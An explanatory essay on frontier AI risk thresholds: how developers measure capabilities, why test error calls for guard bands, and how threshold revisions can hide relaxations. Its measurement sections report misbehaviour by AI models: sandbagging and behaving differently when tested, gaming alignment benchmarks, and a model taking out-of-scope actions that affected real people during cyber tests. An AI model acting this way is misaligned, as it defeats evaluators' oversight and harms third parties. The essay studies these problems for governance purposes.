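# Independent review boards and the revision of AI risk thresholds

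## Risk bands, thresholds and who sets them now

The companies that build the most advanced AI models sort them into ordered *risk bands* according to how much harm they could do. Each band, also called a "tier", "level" or "category", has its own required safeguards, and the boundary between two bands is a *threshold*. When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must strengthen the safeguards, and may have to hold the model back if it cannot. Developers keep revising the thresholds because the tests that place a model in a band are still immature. But anyone who can revise a threshold to make it more accurate can also make it less burdensome. Independent review boards are one proposed way to separate these two kinds of revision.

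The models in question are *frontier AI*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a British government definition, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. The models that meet this definition therefore change over time. GPT-4 and Claude 3 met it in 2024 but would not today.

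### From a test score to a safeguard

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks and compare its success with a benchmark, often the score of human experts. Some evaluations measure general skill, such as hard mathematics. Others measure a specific danger, such as how much more a model helps a person make a harmful biological agent than an ordinary internet search does. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) observe in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, that most AI risk management relies on such tests because they are fairly simple to run. They add that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

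A *safety framework* is a published document in which a developer lists the dangers it worries about, the thresholds for each, the tests, and the safeguards that follow from the results. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds, and more than a dozen had published frameworks by June 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an association of large AI developers. All its members cover at least two of three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions.

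The Forum found that the typical framework has two thresholds. A model crosses the first when it could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and checks whether the model with those safeguards meets the second threshold, which defines acceptable training or deployment.

In its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic sets a threshold, called CB-1 for short, for known chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and deploy them with potentially catastrophic results.

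Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September 2026, reports test results for a model called Claude Mythos 5.1. For much of the work, testers used a "helpful-only" copy without the usual safeguards, because refusals can conceal a model's capabilities. In two long tasks, the model had to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from end to end. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a multiple-choice virology test that includes images, experts average 0.221 and the model scored 0.58. In another test, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus yet pass the screening that gene-synthesis companies run. A model reaches the lower of two levels of concern only if it succeeds on all ten target pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one. Anthropic plans to retire this test because it doubts that a high score would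 mean a working virus.

Specialists also worked with the model and graded its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median grade was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

Anthropic used its own judgement to assign the band, since no formula converts these numbers into one. It concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold and treated it as having crossed, as it had with several predecessors. Because of that decision, it applied several safeguards. Automated filters called classifiers monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, and only approved users get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters, keeps a rapid-response process for the gaps they find, and protects the model's weights (the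 numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. With these safeguards, it judged the remaining risk low "but still not negligible". Anthropic offers the guarded version to the public as Fable, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models that followed in November.

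Safeguards of this kind can also hinder useful research, because dangerous and useful biology overlap. This is one reason developers care where a threshold lies. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came out of work on toxic components of snake venom.

Placing a model in the right band also doesn't guarantee that its safeguards are running. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters were off on the platforms where contractors talk to its models to provide feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's August risk report. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that couldn't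 be attributed to its own teams or deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

CB-2, the threshold above CB-1, covers models that could substitute for the scarce experts needed to invent a new weapon. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below it but restricted the model's help with advanced biology anyway. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites an earlier decision of the same kind as evidence that many of the real decisions are made in a grey area below any threshold, and proposes warning levels there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the November model had not reached CB-2, but wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, "We need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold."

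### Compute, capability and risk

CB-1 is a threshold of one particular kind, and the vocabulary for the kinds comes from Koessler and colleagues.

A *compute threshold* is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. Above it, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk and its provider takes on extra duties. A *capability threshold* is based on something a model can do, as CB-1 is. A *risk threshold* directly limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. Older industries have many risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year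 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues rank the three kinds of threshold by how closely each tracks what people care about, and find that the ones that track it best are the hardest to use. Anyone can count training compute and forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger, so they would use it only as a first filter. Capabilities are a better guide, and testers can measure them. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI.

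A risk threshold states how much danger a company will accept, which a capability threshold alone does not. A company that has written down its tolerable risk in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that a new product's risk is fine, whatever that risk is. It can also swap one safeguard for a better one without reopening the question of how much harm is too much. But the objections to risk thresholds are serious. A hard numerical limit rewards whoever produces the lowest estimate, and choosing the limit means weighing deaths against benefits and costs, all of which are very uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define a risk threshold first, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

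An example with invented numbers shows how the derivation works. Suppose a society will tolerate an AI model raising the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by 1 in 10,000. Ten groups try each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model, so the starting risk is about 1 in 10,000. A model that doubled every group's chance would add the full tolerated increase. The capability threshold should therefore be set at that doubling, and the evaluator has to find a test that would detect it. All the numbers except the tolerated increase are matters of evidence. If it turned out that only five groups try, the capability threshold could move up while the tolerated increase stayed at 1 in 10,000. The tolerated increase is a choice about values, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make it.

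Later writers have kept the distinction but argued over how far it can rest on quantitative estimates. Caputo and colleagues want such estimates wherever they are feasible, and suggest starting with cybersecurity, because organisations already report attacks and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Where estimates are too uncertain, they would use detailed scenarios of harm, and they would use capability thresholds only if scenarios also fail. They object to judging a model apart from its surroundings, since the danger depends on who is using it and what defences exist. They also object to judging each company alone, since the public bears the combined risk from all of them.

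The Frontier Model Forum raises another problem, which is what baseline to use when measuring a model's risk. A developer can compare its model with the world at a fixed date, or with the world as it is now, including every rival model already on sale. A fixed baseline gives a steady standard but may hold back a careful company while careless ones go ahead. With a moving baseline, each new model adds only a little to the risk from what is already available, and total risk can climb without anyone deciding that it should. The Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

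Anthropic has moved away from specifying safeguards in advance. Its first framework matched each capability level with a set of required safeguards. Under the 2026 version, the company keeps its existing protections but no longer lists controls for future levels. Instead, it asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, because in its view nobody can yet say in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a fair description of the current tests, but the approach relies heavily on the judgment of whoever assesses the argument.

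### Who draws the lines

Frontier AI companies mostly set their own risk bands and thresholds. Caputo and colleagues called the setting of risk levels "an important political question currently being left to frontier AI companies". The frameworks of three leading developers support this. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company still listed as current on 2 December 2026, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as revised in April 2025 and Google's Frontier Safety Framework as revised in September 2025.

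| Developer | Lowest chemical and biological threshold | Who judges the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and deploying non-novel weapons | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group and under the oversight of a board committee |
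| Google | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A governance body inside the company |

The thresholds are worded similarly, but small differences can put the same model in different bands. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is a fixed baseline in the Forum's sense. Anthropic gives no year for CB-1, though it uses 2023 for the threshold above.

Anthropic publishes the most detail about who may change what. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees attached to the company. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals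 being just as dangerous. The same two officers propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic published five versions this way between February and July 2026, and reworded a capability threshold in at least three of them.

An episode from November 2026 shows how much depends on Anthropic's own judgement. One of its thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On 9 November the company wrote that its newest model had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's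 research. Mowshowitz thought the model should also have triggered the threshold, but his objection had no procedural effect because no one outside Anthropic had a vote.

### Review boards and their neighbours

A *review board* is a standing body that advises or decides on thresholds or on compliance with them. Its members and mandate outlast any single case. Several other bodies do similar work. An *auditor* checks conduct against rules someone else wrote. For example, about once a year Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check does not cover the substance of its decisions. A *regulator* is a public authority that can make or enforce rules by law, whether or not the company agrees.

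An *external reviewer* is an outside organisation that a developer engages to examine its evidence, with no standing authority over the thresholds. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used some non-public material to examine Anthropic's case that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Under Anthropic's policy, the decision about the models still belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

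Judging by the published frameworks and related laws, no existing body outside the companies has the final say over frontier AI risk bands. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. But a government can hold powers over a developer without setting the developer's bands. To meet its duties in California and the EU, Anthropic uses a compliance document that it wrote itself, which contains the same CB-1 definition. The threshold that European legislators did set themselves is based on compute, the crudest of the three kinds.

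Anthropic writes in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough, and that independent bodies might do some of this voluntarily in the meantime. The closest thing it has to a review board today is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a standing body that has a say in changes to the thresholds but does not make the final decision. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to demand an external review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewer. It had not yet asked for a review when the August report came out.

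## When a measurement is good enough to move a threshold

Claude Mythos 5.1's score of 0.81 on a pathogen-planning task was just above Anthropic's mark of 0.80. If a second run could just as easily give 0.75, the score doesn't show whether the model is above or below the mark. A developer that wants to move such a mark because its tests have improved has to show what is better about them.

*Measurement maturity* is the degree to which evaluators can rely on a test when they place a model in a risk band. A mature test tracks the harm in question (validity), gives much the same result when repeated, and has an error of known size. The testers have drawn out the model's best performance (*elicitation*). The test also has harder tasks left for a stronger model, and a model can't distort the result by detecting that it is being tested.

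Recent evidence shows problems with all six. Random error is the easiest to handle, because simple arithmetic can allow for it. Some of the other faults bias scores in one direction by an unknown amount.

### Tracking the harm

A precise test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. At a June 2024 workshop, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research applied social scientists' concepts of validity to AI, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). A test has content validity if it covers the parts of what it is supposed to measure, and convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing. Wallach also warned that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most. Anthropic plans to retire its DNA-design test over doubts about validity, since a high score might not mean a working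 virus.

A staff survey at Anthropic shows how validity can fail. The survey covered how staff were using the model and was part of the February 2026 case on automated research, which METR reviewed in May. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was a problem, and METR's earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

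METR also objected that Anthropic's argument dealt with full automation, whereas AI could speed up research a great deal before it did all the work. Anthropic had already had to clarify a related ambiguity in the threshold. The February wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could refer to the overall pace of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. The distinction matters for testing because researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress, for instance if they were short of computing power. A survey about productivity would then measure the wrong quantity.

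Test answers can also be in a model's training data. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in HCAST, a collection METR draws on for this measure, have public solutions. That is about 34% of the collection, as METR acknowledges, and these tasks are almost certainly in the training data of frontier models. It is unclear how many of them are among the 97 HCAST tasks that METR used. A model that remembers an answer looks more skilled than it is, which makes the test result too alarming, while poor elicitation has the opposite effect.

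### Repeats and random error

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on a hacking exercise it had given Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had internet access, as was then standard in the institute's cyber tests, and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

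If the runs were independent, a tester would have had a four in five chance of missing the behaviour in one run and about a 31% chance of missing it in all five of five runs. Even with 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from 11% to 35%. When tests depend on expert graders, differences between the graders add further variation. The three chemists who graded Mythos 5.1 disagreed so widely that a fourth could have changed the overall result.

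In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind the time-horizon measure wrote for METR (2026) that many readers overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. One common mistake is to read the time horizon as the length of time an AI can work on its own.

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Respondents generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, account for uncertainties and be open to outside verification. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, and they named the limits of model evaluations among the obstacles. The survey is two years old. It also did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have tilted the answers in their favour.

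### From random error to an action limit

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard way to account for uncertainty. A factory that must not sell parts below a minimum strength sets a higher limit for the measured value, because some parts that measure just above the minimum are actually weaker than it. The gap between the two limits is called a *guard band*, and it has to be wider when the instrument is less precise.

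The same idea works for AI models. The *action limit* is the test score that triggers safeguards, and it lies below the threshold to allow for measurement error. Suppose that danger begins at a true score of T, and that measured scores scatter around the true score in a bell curve with a standard error of u. About 5% of results will fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the true score. Testers who tolerate a 5% chance of missing a model exactly at the threshold should therefore set the action limit A at

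A = T − 1.645u

They will much less often miss models that are well above the threshold. The 5% is a decision about how much risk to tolerate, which no measurement can determine.

Suppose T is 50 and the original test has a standard error of 10, so the action limit is 50 − 16.45, or about 33.6. A model that scores 40 is above the limit and gets the safeguards of the higher band. The testers then add tasks and run each one several times, which cuts the standard error to 4 and raises the limit to 43.4. The model scores 40 again but moves to the lower band, although the chance of missing a model at the threshold is still 5%.

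Later the testers discover that the improved test understates ability by 8 points, perhaps because they hadn't given models the right tools. A model with a true score of 50 will average only 42. The limit has to fall by the same 8 points, to 35.4, which returns the model that scored 40 to the higher band. Better measurement can loosen a limit or tighten it, so a model's change of band doesn't show whether its developer has relaxed its standards.

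The example also shows how dangerous an unnoticed bias can be. While the limit stood at 43.4, the testers believed they would miss 5% of models at the threshold, but the real figure was 64%.

Guard bands give developers a reason to pay for better tests. Under the original test, a harmless model with a true score of 35 has a 56% chance of triggering safeguards it doesn't need. Under the more precise test, once the testers have corrected for the bias, the chance is about 2%. But a developer can also benefit from understating its error. If it claims a standard error of 4 for an unbiased test when the real one is 10, it will set the limit at 43.4 and miss about a quarter of the models whose true score is at the threshold. Anyone who checks a revised limit therefore has to check the error estimate as well as the scores.

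### An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2

In 2026 one measurement came very close to Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In August the company publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

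Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also made its own estimate, judging that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3. With an error that wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. If the interval covers 90% or 95% of the plausible values, and errors are proportional, so that half the true figure is as likely as double, the guard-band formula puts the action limit at about 1.3 or 1.4. Under a 5% rule, Anthropic would have had to act well before any estimate reached 2.

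Anthropic could object to this calculation on two grounds. First, METR's figure covers all acceleration, and AI probably accounts for most of it but not all. Second, the threshold is an early warning, so the company may feel it already includes a margin. But that margin is meant to leave time before real danger arrives, and the warning will come late if measurement error uses it up.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders can do little to settle whether they had. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could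 help other developers move faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it meant. Readers can't calculate a standard error from the public version.

### Errors that run one way

Repeating an evaluation reduces random error but does not correct a fault that lowers every score, such as poor elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety framework and reported that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which testers get the model to reason in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which they take the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but gave no figure for the possible underestimate.

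Good elicitation takes time. Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline because its teams were still refining their elicitation, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This probably made each result more trustworthy, but it also gave models more time to improve between tests. Outside testers have even less time. Before the release of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had access for ten business days, could see the model's reasoning, and ran a small number of its own tests. It based its assessment mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. An outsider with so little access has little chance to find out whether the developer elicited its model's full capabilities.

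Anthropic's first framework had called for a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that a test should give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in training scale away from becoming dangerous. This is a guard band measured in training scale instead of test points, and to set it a developer has to know how fast a dangerous ability grows with training scale. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic made the more basic admission that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed among its limitations that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

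A test can also *saturate*, which means that a model solves nearly every task and the score shows only that the model is at least this capable. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capability, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, though it still misread some subtle instructions. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement on all the available evidence, including the general trend and some information from Anthropic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's own best task-based evaluations of automated research have saturated, and that the company rates the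 risk as low with noticeably less conviction than before.

A developer cannot set a guard band around a saturated score, because nobody knows how far above it the true ability lies. Anthropic had met this problem by February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold at the time for automating junior research work. The company wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule the threshold out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, which is close to what would have been required if the model had crossed the threshold. Taking on duties from the higher band seems a sensible response when a developer can no longer tell which band a model belongs in.

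### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with this awareness may behave better than it otherwise would, or may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This is the biggest problem for tests of a model's intentions, because a test of good behaviour works only if the model would behave the same way outside the test.

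In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's alignment assessment, the set of tests that look for harmful aims and behaviour. METR's confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from ordinary use avoids the problem of staged tests, but it arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model. By August, Anthropic had itself listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

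The 8-point correction in the invented example would not solve this, because it works only if the bias stays the same from one model to the next. A stronger model may well be better at spotting tests, so a correction that testers worked out on one model could be far too small for its successor.

METR returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic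 had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is their most serious criticism for anyone who wants to revise a threshold, because an assessment that would come out as "low" whether the risk was low or high is no evidence either way. Their own reason for agreeing with Anthropic, that models' capabilities are limited, will not last. Models are becoming more capable, and the tests that should show when their capabilities are no longer limited are saturating.

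### Is measurement maturing?

Measurement has improved. The British institute ran one exercise 43 times, when a single run would probably have shown nothing. METR put an interval around its estimate of acceleration. In May METR was criticising a small staff survey, but by November it was working from extensive internal data. Anthropic now publishes a list of the ways its assessments could be wrong.

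Tests go out of date as models improve. In the nine months or so after METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, the measure rose about sixfold, doubling roughly every three and a half months. At that pace, a set of tasks four times as long as the best model can handle would stop giving an upper bound after about seven months. Reviews go out of date too. METR's assessment of the February risk report appeared in May, and the METR (2026) update specifies that it covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not Claude Mythos Preview, which already existed. A test that is mature for one generation of models may be useless for the next, so evidence that supported a revision in spring may not support it in autumn.

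Cotra (2026), a writer on AI risk, is more pessimistic in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calling the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether its training taught it to game the benchmark. If Cotra is right, a review board could check a developer's figures in this area without knowing what they mean.

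The objection is strong for misalignment, but it doesn't fully apply to chemical, biological and cyber risks. For those risks, evaluators can at least compare a model with human experts, or compare what people achieve with and without it, even if they disagree about how well the result predicts harm.

Some of the faults are also much easier to repair than others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts problems into three kinds: those on which science has reached no consensus, those where experts agree but developers haven't followed the agreed practice, and those where AI practices conflict with established risk management. A miscounted survey answer and a missing prompting technique look like failures of practice, which a reviewer can get fixed by insisting on better work. Evaluation awareness looks like a gap in the science. A board can reject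 a reassuring result that depends on ignoring it, but can't demand a method that nobody has.

Raising an action limit therefore takes more evidence than lowering one. A developer that wants to raise a limit has to show that its test doesn't understate what models can do. This requires thorough elicitation, harder tasks in reserve and some reason to think the model didn't behave differently because it was being tested. One credible demonstration that the test missed something may be enough to justify lowering a limit. This asymmetry can lead to unnecessary safeguards that get in the way of legitimate research, so a developer should be able to have a limit raised again when a test really does improve. For automated research and misalignment, though, the evidence at the end of 2026 could justify lowering an action limit but not raising one.

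## Correcting a threshold versus accepting more risk

A developer may revise a threshold because measurement has improved, but also in response to competitors, the cost of its safeguards or a badly worded rule. These revisions can look much the same to outsiders.

A developer can revise a threshold in five ways. It can change the value, for example by raising an action limit because a test has become more precise. It can change the metric, for example by tracking the pace of AI progress instead of the tasks a single model can do. It can clarify a definition that readers had understood in two ways. It can change the scope, meaning the dangers, models or attackers the threshold covers. Or it can change the consequence, meaning what the company must do once a model crosses the threshold.

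Any of these is a *correction* if it reflects better measurement and leaves the tolerated risk unchanged, and a *relaxation* if it allows more risk. A relaxation can still be the right decision. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that nobody could risk writing strict rules if rules could never be loosened. But a relaxation is a choice about how much danger to accept, and a developer that presents one as a technical fix avoids defending that choice.

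### What each mistake costs

The guard-band formula started from a 5% chance of missing a model exactly at the threshold. People usually choose such a figure by weighing how bad it would be to miss a model at or above the threshold against how bad it would be to flag one below it.

Suppose that a model with a certain score has a chance q of really being above the threshold. If the developer adds safeguards and the model was harmless, it has restricted people needlessly, at a cost R. If it adds none and the model was dangerous, it has missed a danger, at a cost M. The expected cost of adding safeguards is (1 − q)R, and the expected cost of leaving them off is qM. The two are equal when q has the value

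p = R / (R + M)

Safeguards do less expected harm than going without them when the probability of danger is above a threshold, p. If a missed danger is 19 times as harmful as a needless restriction, p is 1/20, or 5%.

Strictly, this 5% is the chance that a model with a given score is dangerous, whereas the guard band is based on the chance that a model at the threshold gets a low score. The two probabilities are equal if measurement errors are symmetrical and the testers know nothing about the model except its score. If they know more, for instance that its predecessor was already close to the threshold, they should include that in the calculation.

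The rule distinguishes correcting a threshold from relaxing it, though both change the number. In the earlier example, cutting the standard error from 10 to 4 raised the action limit by almost ten points. That was a correction, because the tolerated chance of a miss stayed at 5%. Now suppose the developer keeps the better test but decides that a missed danger is a loss of only 9 units. The tolerated chance rises to 10%, and the limit goes from 43.4 to 44.9. This change is much smaller, but it is a relaxation because it doubles the tolerated chance of a miss.

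Facts do help determine how harmful each error is. If new filters block fewer legitimate biologists, a needless restriction does less harm, so p should fall and safeguards should start at a lower score. Halving R in the example lowers p to about 2.6%. But no test can establish how much blocked research is as bad as one death. The value of p also depends on whose losses count. A developer loses sales when it restricts a model, while the public would suffer most of the harm from an attack. A company that counted only 4 of the 19 units of harm would tolerate a 20% chance of a miss.

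### Edits that are hard to classify

Some revisions remove the number from a threshold. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example from Google DeepMind, whose threshold for automated AI research used to refer to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The revised wording is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

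DeepMind could defend the edit by arguing that the "e.g." had made 2x only an example, and that a precise figure may be misleading when nobody can measure acceleration precisely. But if the measurement error is large, it is better to keep the number and act well below it, because an action limit has to be set against some number. The missing dates may matter even more. The old baseline was fixed at 2020 to 2024, while "historical rates" can come to include the faster years that followed, so the same pace will look less and less like an acceleration. The new phrase could also turn out to be stricter, if the company decides that 1.5x is substantial. Until DeepMind explains how it will interpret the phrase, nobody can show that the tolerated risk is unchanged, and a reviewer would be right to treat the edit as a possible relaxation.

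A change to what a threshold triggers can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the original threshold had been an attempt to have something in place while it worked out the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities needed the stronger safeguards at the levels it had first considered. If that is right, the edit was a correction, like discovering that five groups attempt attacks rather than ten. But Anthropic did not say how much risk it would tolerate, so an outsider cannot check.

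In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that its biological threat scenarios involve many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen because someone finds a way around the filters than because someone steals the model. It added that few employees could steal a model. These are reasonable grounds for thinking the added risk is small, but Anthropic was still accepting more risk, so the change was a small relaxation by the definition above.

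Anthropic said it wanted its May 2026 change to CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, to "better track the threat model of concern", but the change also reduced what the threshold covers. The new focus is on models that can replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that route to a weapon.

### How much of a revision readers can see

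Nobody can classify an edit without knowing about it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often developers' explanations of their revisions would alert a reader to an edit. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and whatever each had published to explain its revisions, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result.

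The developer had published an explanation for eight of the twelve pairs. Under a strict standard, the explanation must reveal which commitment changed and in which direction. By that standard, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) went unidentified. Under a lenient standard, which only requires naming the general class of commitment, 30% went unidentified. The 34% that met only the lenient standard are changes for which a developer wrote something like "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive" without saying which requirements.

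Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Developers were also less open about these changes. Under the strict standard, they left 70% unidentified, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

The 75% excludes 173 commitments that developers added, and including them lowers the share to about 48%. Zhu also counted any change that went in both directions as a weakening, but excluding these mixed cases only lowers the 75% to 70%. More importantly, a company can weaken a commitment without relaxing a threshold or allowing more risk, for example by dropping a useless test. Only 69 of the material changes concerned triggers and thresholds. So the study shows that developers mostly loosen the wording when they revise existing commitments,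 but it can't show how much extra risk they accept.

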